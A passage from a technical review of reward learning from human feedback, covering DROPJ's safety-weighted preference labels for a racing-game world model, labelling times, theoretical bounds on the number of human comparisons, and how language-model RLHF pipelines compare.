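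The researchers tested this on the racing game. They first drove 600 real episodes themselves, mostly carefully but with some deliberate mistakes, and trained a world model on the recordings. A user then drove inside the world model with the arrow keys. After each key press, the model predicted the next state and drew it on the screen. The user could leave the imagined road on purpose so that the clips would include mistakes. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, or five minutes of play, were enough. A program then cut random pairs of 20-step clips from this session, and the user compared 500 pairs in about 66 minutes.

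If the real episodes also took about 30 seconds, the 600 recordings required about five hours of driving. So here too, people spent much longer collecting data for the world model than giving judgements.

Kazantzidis and colleagues call the method "one-shot" because all the clips come from a single session, whereas ReQueST composes new clips after each round of labels. When they ran ReQueST with a real user, its best model needed 3,675 labels, covering 75 clips with 49 transitions each. Labelling took about 102 minutes, and the user waited another 242 minutes while ReQueST composed the clips.

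To isolate the effect of play, they also collected labels in ReQueST's three categories for clips from the user's driving. This took 2,205 labels, or about 61 minutes of labelling, plus the five minutes of play. The resulting car earned more reward than ReQueST's at every number of labels they tried. The user's clips scored 25.6 on a standard measure of diversity and ReQueST's scored 14.4, which may help explain the difference.

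However, the improvement in driving could be luck. A difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.06), and researchers usually require less than 5%. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues from the same year, made a stronger claim, reporting significant gains in reward over ReQueST for all the other methods. It also evaluated the best ReQueST model by reward alone, which reduces the wait from about four hours to 145 minutes.

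The wait would matter less if the designers composed many clips at once, as Rahtz and colleagues did for their second round, but play would still save a lot of computation.

A person can drive a toy car inside a world model with a keyboard, but a two-armed robot is harder to control. Several groups have recently built simulators for controlling such robots, though their operators record demonstrations for a policy to imitate rather than clips for people to judge. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), operators use a keyboard or inexpensive control arms. In *RynnWorld-Teleop* (2026), operators control robot hands by moving their own, and the simulator generates more than 40 images per second on a single graphics processor. Policies trained only on its recordings worked on real robots.

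Other results suggest that experience from a world model is useful but doesn't fully replace real experience. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), policies trained only on imagined demonstrations had some success on all four tasks, but did worse on each than policies trained on real ones. *DreamFAR* (2026) tested a robot on putting three bags of chips into a basket. Adding 75 imagined demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled its result, to 63%, but the addition also doubled the amount of data, and there were only ten trials. None of these groups used the operator's play to train a reward model, so DROPJ's way of collecting clips remains untested on robots.

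### How a reason changes the label

In DROPJ, the user first says whether each clip is safe, and these answers are the "justifications". If only one clip is safe, it counts as the better one and the user has no more questions to answer. If both are safe, the user says which one they prefer or that the clips are equally good.

Each answer becomes a target $\mu$, the probability that the reward model should assign to the first clip being better. In the ordinary method, the target is 1, 0 or one half. Kazantzidis and colleagues reserve 1 and 0 for safety:

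| Answer about safety | Answer about preference | Target $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | Not asked | 1 |
| Only the second clip is safe | Not asked | 0 |
| Neither is safe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Both are safe | First is better | 0.75 |
| Both are safe | Second is better | 0.25 |
| Both are safe | Equally good | 0.5 |

The reward model trains on these targets with the usual cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, between the clips' total rewards. With a target of 0.75, the loss rises if the difference grows beyond that. With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the reward model can learn that staying on the road is worth far more than driving fast, even if the user never says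 how much more.

Suppose the model gives the first clip a 60% chance of being better. An answer based on safety then changes the model more than an answer based on any other reason, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in total reward has a magnitude of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for safety and 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15 for other reasons.

Kazantzidis and colleagues present this argument as a theorem that reward models trained with such reasons prioritise safety. Their proof applies when the model is uncertain. If the model already predicts 90%, the safety label pushes the prediction up with a strength of 0.1, while the ordinary label pulls it down with 0.15. The proof also gives no limit on how often the car will leave the road, so the case for DROPJ depends on the experiments.

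The scheme also discards some information. A car with one wheel on the kerb and a car deep in the grass are both unsafe, so the target for that pair is 0.5, and the reward model never learns directly from the labels that one is worse.

### Safer and slower driving

In a conference paper, Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the car trained with reasons earned an average reward of 2,097 and never went on the grass in the tests. The car trained without them earned 2,423 but spent 6.3% of its time on the grass or kerb. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers also saw that the car that had learned from reasons slowed down for bends, while the other cars often didn't and sometimes spun out. They suggest using plain preferences for racing and adding reasons for driving in a city centre.

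For comparison, a standard reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward earned about 2,800, but it was on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues report no unsafe steps for the methods that use a world model. Their count excludes the mistakes they made on purpose in the 600 recordings, because they assume that recordings of past failures already exist. Rahtz and colleagues counted such events against their own method.

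The significance tests compare the best model from each method, with each model driving ten test episodes. They therefore account for luck in the choice of tracks, but they don't measure how much the results would vary with another user or another training run.

In a harder version of the game, the road also had potholes and other cars. This version took 800 recordings, 30 minutes of imagined driving and 1,500 comparisons, which took nearly four hours to judge. The user named the most serious hazard in each pair, and that hazard's weight set the target. Designers could use the weights to choose which hazards mattered most. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weight for grass from 1 to 0.98, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more often.

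Such a small change probably had a visible effect because, under the formula, a reward difference of only 3.9 is enough to reach a target of 0.98, while with a target of 1 the difference can keep growing without limit.

The weights are hard to set when one accident leads to another. With a lower weight for collisions, the car also hit more potholes, since other cars pushed it into them. In this version, weighting ordinary preferences below safety no longer had a clear advantage. The user had marked down clips in which the car headed towards an obstacle without hitting it, so the ordinary preferences were partly about safety.

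### Fewer recordings, new colours and wrong answers

Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped at 600 recordings of 30 seconds each because the world model's prediction error was no longer improving much. But a car trained with reasons drove almost as well when the world model had learned from only 25 recordings (12.5 minutes in total), even though that model could barely reproduce a bend. The car trained on plain preferences got noticeably worse with 25. With 10, both cars could do little more than move. Good planning may therefore be possible with a much less accurate world model than the one trained on 600 recordings. In the harder game, the car generally needed more recordings.

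The planner probably helped, because a world model doesn't have to be very accurate to rank a few plans over a short time. For each decision, the planner chose among 15 action sequences, all built from sensible manoeuvres such as driving straight, turning or braking, and it looked only 15 steps ahead.

The car coped with several changes to the game. It could drive the track in the opposite direction, did about as well on a wider road, and managed when either the road or the grass had a new colour. When both had new colours, it drove considerably worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to give high rewards for grey and low rewards for green. That is plausible, but the world model hadn't been trained on the new colours either, and the test can't show which of the two failed.

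The researchers tested the effect of wrong labels by changing answers at random. Changing 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe did little harm to DROPJ, but made the methods without reasons much worse. Mistakes about safety did more damage. DROPJ tolerated some of them when up to 10% of the answers were wrong, but failed above 15%.

A second person answered the same 600 queries. Where both people gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, which is well within what DROPJ tolerated. With a reward model trained on the second person's answers, the car also stayed off the grass and earned 2,086 on average. It drove a little closer to the edge of the road, probably because the second person had accepted borderline clips that the first had rejected or skipped.

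This agreement depends partly on skipping. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 queries, or 29%, either because the world model had generated something impossible or because the right answer was unclear. The 500 queries in the main experiment also seem to include skipped ones. If the user skipped at the same rate, the reward model was trained on about 350 comparisons. The second person also judged clips from the same world model and play session, so the experiment didn't test whether another person's play session would have produced equally useful clips.

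Designers might reduce skipping by filtering out physically impossible clips first. *WorldPhy* (2026) trains a model to recognise them in videos of robots. Four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated videos on six aspects of physical plausibility and on whether the robot followed its instructions, producing more than 12,000 usable ratings. These ratings are also human labels, but they measure the quality of the world model's output rather than what people want from the robot. A filter like this could be used for many tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it would reduce the number of labels needed in a pipeline like DROPJ.

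### How long does a label take?

The labels in these studies can be compared by the time they take. The figures for sketches come from the contractors' total hours, and the hourly rates are calculated.

| Label | Average time | Labels per hour | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category for one transition | 1.7 seconds | 2,170 | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
| Comparison of two clips | 7.1 seconds | 510 | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
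| Comparison with a safety question | 7.9 seconds | 460 | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
| Comparison with a choice of three hazards | 9.1 seconds | 400 | Kazantzidis and colleagues |
| Sketch over 50 frames | 51 seconds | 70 | Rahtz and colleagues |

The safety question added less than a second to a comparison. When a clip is unsafe, the user answers this question instead of the preference question, so they often have no more to decide than before.

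A sketch takes about seven times as long as a comparison. But 70 sketches contain about 2,500 reward values, which is close to the 2,170 categories a person can assign in an hour. So sketching isn't much faster per value than categorising.

Comparing categories and preferences by feedback time is also fairer. After 20 minutes of feedback in the racing game, all the cars trained on preferences earned considerably more than the car trained on categories, although the user had answered far fewer queries for them.

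Comparisons took about twice as long as the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017. This may be because imagined clips are harder to interpret, but the tasks and interfaces also differed. Response times also varied widely, and for comparisons with a safety question the standard deviation was 5.8 seconds, nearly as large as the average.

### Studies with more people

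Two people are too few to show how much the results depend on who gives the feedback, but some studies without a world model have used more. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated clips from a fixed collection, and the researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, which a simulated judge would not do. The researchers interpret this as evidence of preferences that the true reward doesn't capture, but inconsistent rating would produce much the same pattern.

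In a clearer case, Cao and colleagues showed volunteers the total reward of each clip, yet in some pairs most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. A program that compares true rewards would have chosen the higher-scoring clip, so experiments with simulated judges can misrepresent what people prefer as well as how reliably they answer.

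Sometimes the researchers give the feedback themselves, as in *CLARIFY* (2025), where they supplied 20 or 100 labels per run on 1.5-second clips. They knew the tasks well, so outsiders might have needed more labels.

How easy the questions are to answer also matters. *CRED* (2026) tested a new way of choosing pairs of robot trajectories, which participants saw as arrows drawn over the scene. Participants found its questions easier to judge and less mentally demanding than those from the two rival methods. The instructions told participants what to value so that the researchers could check the learned reward against a known answer. The study therefore doesn't show what participants would have wanted without instructions.

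*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also examines asking for reasons, comparing reward models trained on preferences alone with ones trained on preferences and reasons. It adds the learned reward to one the environment already provides, whereas DROPJ has to learn the whole reward from people.

To combine feedback from several people, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts each person's real-time scores into comparisons and trains a separate reward model for each person. These models then vote on which clip in each pair is better, and the winning answers train a final reward model. Voting can cancel out one person's mistakes. But if one person thinks that driving close to the kerb is fine and two others don't, the majority wins even though nobody made a mistake.

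## What does theory say about the number of labels?

The label counts reported so far range from 50 comparisons for a simulated walking robot to 5,500 for an Atari game, and each applies to one method on one task. A proof can cover a whole class of tasks, but only under assumptions that few real tasks meet exactly.

### Twenty questions

Suppose a designer has $2^{20}$ candidate reward functions, about a million, and considers them equally likely. A yes/no answer can at best rule out half of them, so picking the right one takes at least 20 answers. If a tenth of the answers are wrong at random, each carries at most $1 - H(0.1) = 0.53$ bits, where $H$ is the entropy that Liu and colleagues used to choose queries. An algorithm that is right almost every time then needs at least 20 / 0.53, or about 38 answers, however well it picks its questions.

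Real reward models need more labels than this. The available clips may not include a pair that splits the candidates evenly. Comparisons between clips with similar rewards also provide much less than 0.53 bits each. If the total rewards of two clips differ by 0.1, a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, and it takes more than 500 such answers to get one bit. Rewards also vary continuously, so the number of candidates depends on how precisely the designers want to know them. A reward with ten weights, each set to one of 100 levels, has $100^{10}$ candidates. Telling them apart takes at least 67 answers if all are correct, or 126 if a tenth are wrong.

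The minimum number of labels falls if the designers only need a good plan. If the million candidate rewards led to just 32 different best plans, five perfect answers could be enough. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions always have the same best plan, and the designers can use a world model to identify such rewards without asking anyone a question. Once they have merged the candidates that lead to the same plan, the remaining bits have to come from people or from assumptions about them.

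### Exploring once for every later reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how much experience a world model needs when the task is not yet known. It splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records what happens without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, the agent receives a complete reward function and has to find a good policy using only the recordings.

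They proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy earns an expected return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. This holds for every reward function that anyone supplies later, even if they choose each one after seeing the results of the last. The number of episodes needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. (The formula leaves out logarithms and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small.) The proof assumes that the states and actions form finite lists, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

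To explore, the algorithm takes each state and each step of the episode and sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns policies that maximize this reward. The agent collects its recordings by running these policies at random, and it estimates each transition probability by counting how often an action in one state led to another state. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability don't need accurate estimates, because they hardly affect the return.

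Random driving, which Ha and Schmidhuber used, has no such guarantee. Jin and colleagues point out that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant part of an environment.

Preparing for every possible reward takes more episodes than learning with a known one. If the agent knows the reward from the start, it needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that any reward-free method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$, which is $S$ times as many. With a known reward, the agent only has to learn the average value of the next state. A reward chosen later could give any value to any state, so the agent has to learn the whole distribution over next states.

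Designers need less extra data if they have a limited list of tasks in mind. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for $N$ reward functions whose data requirement has a factor of $\log N$ instead of the extra $S$. A world model for ten driving tasks should therefore need much less data than one for every possible task.

The formula is useless for images because there are too many possible states. Even if each of the 32 numbers in the racing game's compressed image could take only ten values, there would be $10^{32}$ states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces the list of states with $d$ known features of each state and action, and assumes that the dynamics are linear in these features. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), the number of episodes then grows as $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$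 and does not depend on the number of states.

Exploring for every possible reward also conflicts with safety. A later reward might depend on exactly how a car falls off a cliff, so the algorithm learns to drive over the edge. The contractors who explored for Rahtz and colleagues avoided the edge, so their recordings can't support a guarantee for every reward.

None of these results bounds the number of human labels, because they all assume the full reward function is known. When a reward model is used instead, its errors add up over the steps of a plan. If the model is wrong by at most 0.01 at each of 50 steps, its total for any plan is wrong by at most 0.5. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted total can then lose up to 1 point of reward beyond the $\epsilon$ in the theorem, because the model may underrate the best plan by 0.5 and overrate the chosen one by 0.5.

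### Asking people only after exploring

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added the human comparisons and counted them. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows:

1. The agent explores without a reward and learns a model of the dynamics.
2. Using the model, the algorithm looks for pairs of policies that would behave differently in ways that the earlier pairs don't cover.
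3. The agent runs each pair in the real environment and records the two trajectories.
4. People compare the trajectories in each pair, all in one batch.
5. The algorithm fits a reward to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model and plans with it.

The reward must be a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, so people's answers are used only to estimate the weights $\theta$. For a car, the features might be new road covered, distance driven off the road, speed and jerkiness. If the first pairs of trajectories differ only in speed, the answers leave the weight on off-road distance unknown, so the next pair should differ in how far the car drives off the road. Choosing pairs this way doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, so the same trajectories can be used to learn many rewards, but it may also use up comparisons on features that nobody cares about.

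With high probability, REGIME finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after a number of human comparisons on the order of

$$N_{\text{human}} \approx \frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

This version omits logarithms, the sizes of the features and weights, and the horizon, which enters the full bound as at least $H^4$. The numbers of states and actions don't appear. Zhan and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm that learned the dynamics and the reward together and asked for a comparison after every pair of trajectories. Its bound, for trajectories and comparisons alike, was

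$$\frac{S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

REGIME needs the same total number of trajectories, but the number people have to compare scales with only the second term. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, 10 features and $\kappa^2 = 91$, the first term is 50 million and the second is about 9,100. REGIME saves labels because people no longer answer questions while the agent is still learning how the environment works. Both terms leave out constants, so these figures don't predict actual label counts.

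Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of comparisons needed, so they do not prove that the earlier algorithm needs more than REGIME.

The number of human comparisons doesn't depend on the dynamics because the reward is assumed to be linear in its features. Without useful features, a designer could give every combination of state and action its own feature. Then $d = SA$, and the number of comparisons would depend on the number of states through $d^2$. In the example, $d$ would rise from 10 to 5,000 and the number of comparisons would grow 250,000-fold. Someone therefore has to know in advance which features matter, and the theorem's count doesn't include the work of finding them.

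The factor $\kappa$ measures how little an answer reveals when one trajectory is far better than the other. If the total rewards differ by 8, a Bradley–Terry judge picks the worse trajectory about once in 3,000 comparisons, and if they differ by 10, about once in 22,000. It takes thousands of answers to tell these cases apart. For trajectories whose total reward can't exceed $r_{\max}$, the definition gives $\kappa = 2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$. (The paper prints $2r_{\max}$ in the exponents, which doesn't match its own definition.)

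| Largest total reward | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million |

Long trajectories with rewards at every step make this factor enormous. Zhan and colleagues therefore also consider comparisons between two actions in the same state, where the person judges how well things could still turn out after each. One clumsy turn of the wheel usually does little harm if the driving afterwards is good, so the judged outcomes differ less and the factor is smaller. But the person has to imagine the best possible continuation, which is harder than comparing two finished clips.

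REGIME's search over all pairs of policies may also be too slow. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to be more practical. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms for the hard parts and chooses informative queries with some random exploration. It also updates the policy less often to reduce the work for people.

### Good or bad, with a margin

In both bounds above, halving the permitted loss $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of comparisons. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, avoided this for a simpler kind of label. After exploring without a reward, their algorithm picks single state-action pairs from the recordings and asks a person whether each action was good or bad. The number of queries is at most on the order of

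$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\dim$ measures the complexity of the functions that might describe the person's answers, and is proportional to $d$ for linear functions. Neither $\epsilon$ nor the complexity of the dynamics appears, although the amount of exploration depends on both.

The margin $\Delta$ explains why. The true reward is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, and for every action the person must be right with a probability above $0.5 + \Delta$. Once the algorithm has estimated these probabilities to within the margin, it can round them to get every reward exactly right, so more labels would change nothing. Lowering the person's accuracy from 80% to 60% shrinks the margin from 0.3 to 0.1 and makes the bound nine times as large.

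Kong and Yang also ran a small simulation. To get within 0.02 of the best policy, their algorithm needed about 70 queries, compared with about 200 for one that didn't choose its queries. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 steps in the environment. So the number of queries still depended on the target accuracy in practice, presumably because an agent can do fairly well before all its rewards are right.

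The margin is a strong assumption. Some actions are borderline, such as driving with one wheel on the kerb, and people may be split evenly on them. With no margin the bound is infinite, though an agent might do well without settling those cases. If people can only label actions good or bad, they also can't mark a crash as worse than a scratch.

### Dividing a budget between dynamics and reward

These theorems treat learning the dynamics and learning the reward as separate costs. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, asked how to divide one budget between them. They began by working out how the two kinds of error combine. For any given policy, the gap between its imagined return and its real return is at most

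$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{with } M = \frac{(1+L_\pi)\,\gamma L_r}{1-(1+L_\pi)\,\gamma L_f}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the reward model's largest error at any single step, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest error in the predicted next state. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change. Together with $\gamma$, they determine $M$, the weight of a dynamics error relative to an equally large reward error.

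Reward errors add up over the steps. A dynamics error also puts the imagined agent in a slightly wrong state. The policy then chooses a slightly wrong action, and the next prediction starts from that state and action. With $\gamma = 0.8$, $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_r = L_\pi = 1$, $M$ is 8 and the bound is $5\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + 40\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$.

The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$, so that discounting outweighs the growth of errors. This condition may fail near a cliff, where a small difference in position determines whether a car falls.

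For the budget, Timor and colleagues assume that both errors shrink as power laws, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} = A_d N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} = A_r N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$, where $N_{\text{dyn}}$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_{\text{rew}}$ the number of reward samples. Their Theorem 1 gives the ratio that minimises the bound:

$$\frac{N_{\text{dyn}}}{N_{\text{rew}}} = M\,\frac{\alpha\, c_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\, c_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}},$$

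where $c_{\text{rew}}$ and $c_{\text{dyn}}$ are the costs per sample. The errors on the right depend on the numbers of samples on the left, so designers have to solve the equation rather than read off the answer.

Suppose a transition costs a tenth of a cent, a reward sample costs one dollar, and the budget is 1,400 dollars. Let both errors equal $1/\sqrt{N}$, and keep the constants from the example, so that $M$ is 8. If $x$ is the ratio of transitions to reward samples, the ratio of the errors is $1/\sqrt{x}$, and the equation becomes $x = 8 \times 1{,}000 / \sqrt{x}$, which gives $x = 8{,}000^{2/3} = 400$. One reward sample and its 400 transitions cost 1.40 dollars, so the budget buys 1,000 reward samples and 400,000 transitions. The bound on the return error is $5/\sqrt{1{,}000} + 40/\sqrt{400{,}000}$, or 0.22.

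The table shows how the answer changes with the price of a reward sample or the planning horizon, which is effectively shorter when $\gamma$ is smaller.

| Change to the example | Transitions per reward sample | Reward samples | Transitions | Budget spent on reward samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 71% |
| A reward sample costs 12.5 cents | 100 | 6,222 | 622,200 | 56% |
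| $\gamma$ falls to 0.5 | 159 | 1,208 | 191,800 | 86% |

Cheaper reward samples make up more of the mix, consistent with the theorem, but a smaller share of the spending. A shorter horizon also shifts the mix towards reward samples, because dynamics errors have less time to build up. In the work of Rahtz and colleagues, 94% of the human time went into recordings. If the designers in the original example spent the same share of their budget on transitions, the bound would rise from 0.22 to 0.58. Nobody has measured these constants or error curves for Rahtz and colleagues' arena, so this doesn't mean they chose badly.

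### How well does the formula predict?

Timor and colleagues measured how prediction error falls with more data in an artificial environment where frozen random networks determined both the next state and the reward. They trained new networks on 2,000 to 200,000 samples, with 100 runs at each size. The fitted error curves were $0.34\,N^{-0.11}$ for the dynamics and $90.4\,N^{-0.96}$ for the reward, where $N$ is the number of samples. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only 22%. One likely reason is that the reward was a single number, while the next state consisted of 12 numbers.

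With such curves, the share of transitions that need a reward falls as the budget grows, at least in this environment. Under the conditions behind Theorem 1, a designer who collected 100 times as many transitions should collect only about 14 times as many reward samples. This calculation uses the fitted curves directly, but they describe average squared errors, while the theorem is about worst-case errors that aren't squared. Taking square roots of the fitted errors changes the answer to about 27 times.

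The bound on the return gap held in all 525 tests, but it was usually far too high. In the typical test, it was 29 times the real gap for one group of environments and 286 times for the other. This looseness also distorts the recommended ratio of transitions to reward samples. In 30 tests with simple linear dynamics, the formula overestimated the best ratio by a factor of about 2,000. If the worked example's 400 transitions per reward sample were overestimated by that much, the best ratio would be one transition for every five reward samples.

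Replacing the worst-case constants with measurements of how much each error actually changed the return made the predictions much more accurate, typically within about 6% in the non-trivial cases. But those measurements require the true dynamics and reward, which a designer who is still collecting data doesn't know.

Designers also can't use the formula to work out how many comparisons to collect, because each reward sample in this theory is the exact reward for one state and action. A comparison carries far less information, so designers would have to measure a separate error curve for comparisons, which might be much flatter than $N^{-0.96}$. Reward sketches could have yet another curve.

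### Deep networks and inconsistent people

A deep reward model learns its own features, so the $d$ in these theorems has no obvious value. Kong and Yang list linear functions and polynomials among those with bounded complexity, but not deep networks. Designers could fit the theory more closely by freezing the features of a pretrained world model and training only a linear layer on top, so that $d$ is the number of features. For the 288 numbers that Reddy and colleagues fed to their reward model, $d^2$ would be about 83,000, even before the other factors. Christiano and colleagues taught robots with 700 comparisons, so the upper bounds are probably very pessimistic. If what people want isn't a weighted sum of the frozen features, some error will remain however many labels they give.

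The dynamics can be learned without asking people even when rewards aren't linear, because recorded transitions stay accurate whatever people want. The claim that one batch of questions is enough is less secure, because it relies on known features that connect the judged trajectories to everything the agent might do later. Without those features, a better agent can reach situations where the reward model's predictions are unreliable, as happened in Pong when all the labels came from the start of training. *OPRIDE* (2026), which selects its questions from fixed recordings, guards against this by discounting future rewards more heavily where its reward estimates vary, which makes the agent more cautious but doesn't add labels for those situations.

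The information bound still holds for deep networks, although nobody knows how many candidates to count. The basic rule for dividing a budget is to spend the next dollar on whichever kind of data would improve the agent's behaviour more, and applying it doesn't require the worst-case constants. Designers can estimate which kind that is by adding a little of each and testing the agent, if they can do so safely.

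Inconsistent answers raise the number of labels if the mistakes are random, and a large enough number can average them out. Timor and colleagues prove something similar for noisy rewards during policy training. If the noise is independent at every step and zero on average, it makes the direction of each policy update less precise but doesn't shift it systematically. Suppose designers can pay several independent annotators to rate each step and use the average. Under the formula, this is no better or worse than spending the same money on more trajectories with one annotator each. (The calculation counts only the annotators' pay.)

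A finished reward model makes consistent errors rather than this kind of random error. If it overrates grass, it does so every time the agent drives there, so more imagined driving won't cancel the mistake. Systematic mistakes by people cause the same problem, because a labeller who can't see a hazard will keep approving of it however many clips they judge.

How much damage this does depends on the assumed model of human choice. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested simulated people with various biases, in random environments and a driving task. Using the wrong model of their behaviour to infer their rewards did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of view. An algorithm that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the nearby reward is nearly as good or better. The paper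 infers rewards from actions rather than comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry model makes the same kind of assumption about how choices reflect rewards.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, small biases can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also found conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Where those conditions hold, studying how people actually answer questions can improve the reward in a way that collecting more answers can't.

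## Do language models trained with human feedback follow the same recipe?

Developers of language models also start with pretraining that needs no human judgements. The network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then train a reward model on human comparisons and use reinforcement learning to make the network write text with a higher predicted reward. These steps match the two-stage pipeline, but the pretrained network is used for a different purpose. If the two methods are similar enough to compare, language models offer far more evidence on label counts than racing games and simulated robots do.

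### What the pretrained network is for

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taught networks to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They took pretrained networks of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to reproduce summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Copies of the result became both the reward model and the policy. The reward model got a new final layer, which outputs a single number for a post and its summary, and learned from human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy wrote summaries, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to maximise

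$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the fine-tuned network it started from. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the original network to write a certain summary, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of summary the reward model has seen, which limits over-optimisation (exploiting the reward model's mistakes).

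*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same three steps of fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, used to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows a wide range of written instructions.

| | Two-stage pipeline | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicts the next state from past states and an action | Predicts the next token from the text so far |
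| Reward model | A new network, sometimes on top of the world model's features | A copy of the pretrained network with a new final layer |
| Policy | A planner, or a controller trained from scratch | Another copy of the pretrained network |
| Choosing actions | Compares imagined futures | Writes the next token directly |

In the terms used for the racing car, a language model writing a summary has the text so far as its state and the next token as its action. The next state is the old text with the new token at the end, so there are no dynamics to learn. Pretraining instead teaches the network $p(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability that a human writer would choose each token, which makes the network a policy. The equivalent for the car would be learning how people steer from recordings of human drivers, rather than learning what steering does to the car.

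But text also describes events and conversations. To predict how a story continues after someone drops a glass, or how a customer replies to a rude email, a network has to learn something about how objects and people behave. Developers could use this knowledge to simulate a user's reaction to several possible answers and pick the best. Standard training doesn't do this. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the policy writes a complete summary and then receives a single reward for it.

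There is also some evidence that predicting text doesn't teach a network enough about the consequences of its own actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) argues that this is a weakness of pretraining on static text, and adds a training stage to correct it. The network acts in a text environment, predicts the environment's response and earns a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the actual response. This stage uses no human labels and no information about whether the network completed its task. On simulated household chores, it raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter network from 13% to 33%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on task success then raised the rate to 88%, compared with 81% without the added stage.

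Even in this experiment, one network serves as both world model and policy, and it doesn't search through imagined futures before acting. The final reward came from the environment's record of success, so the experiment can't show that this approach needs fewer human judgements. The networks were also fairly small, and larger ones may already predict the consequences of actions better.

### How many comparisons did developers collect?

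For summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, about 90 times the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot. The training set took thousands of hours of paid work. If people spent at least 2,000 hours in total, all of it comparing summaries, each comparison took at least 110 seconds on average. People judged the robot clips in three to five seconds. Summaries take longer partly because people have to read the post before they can judge them. The comparison count also excludes the roughly 117,000 summaries used in fine-tuning, which Reddit users had already written for their own purposes.

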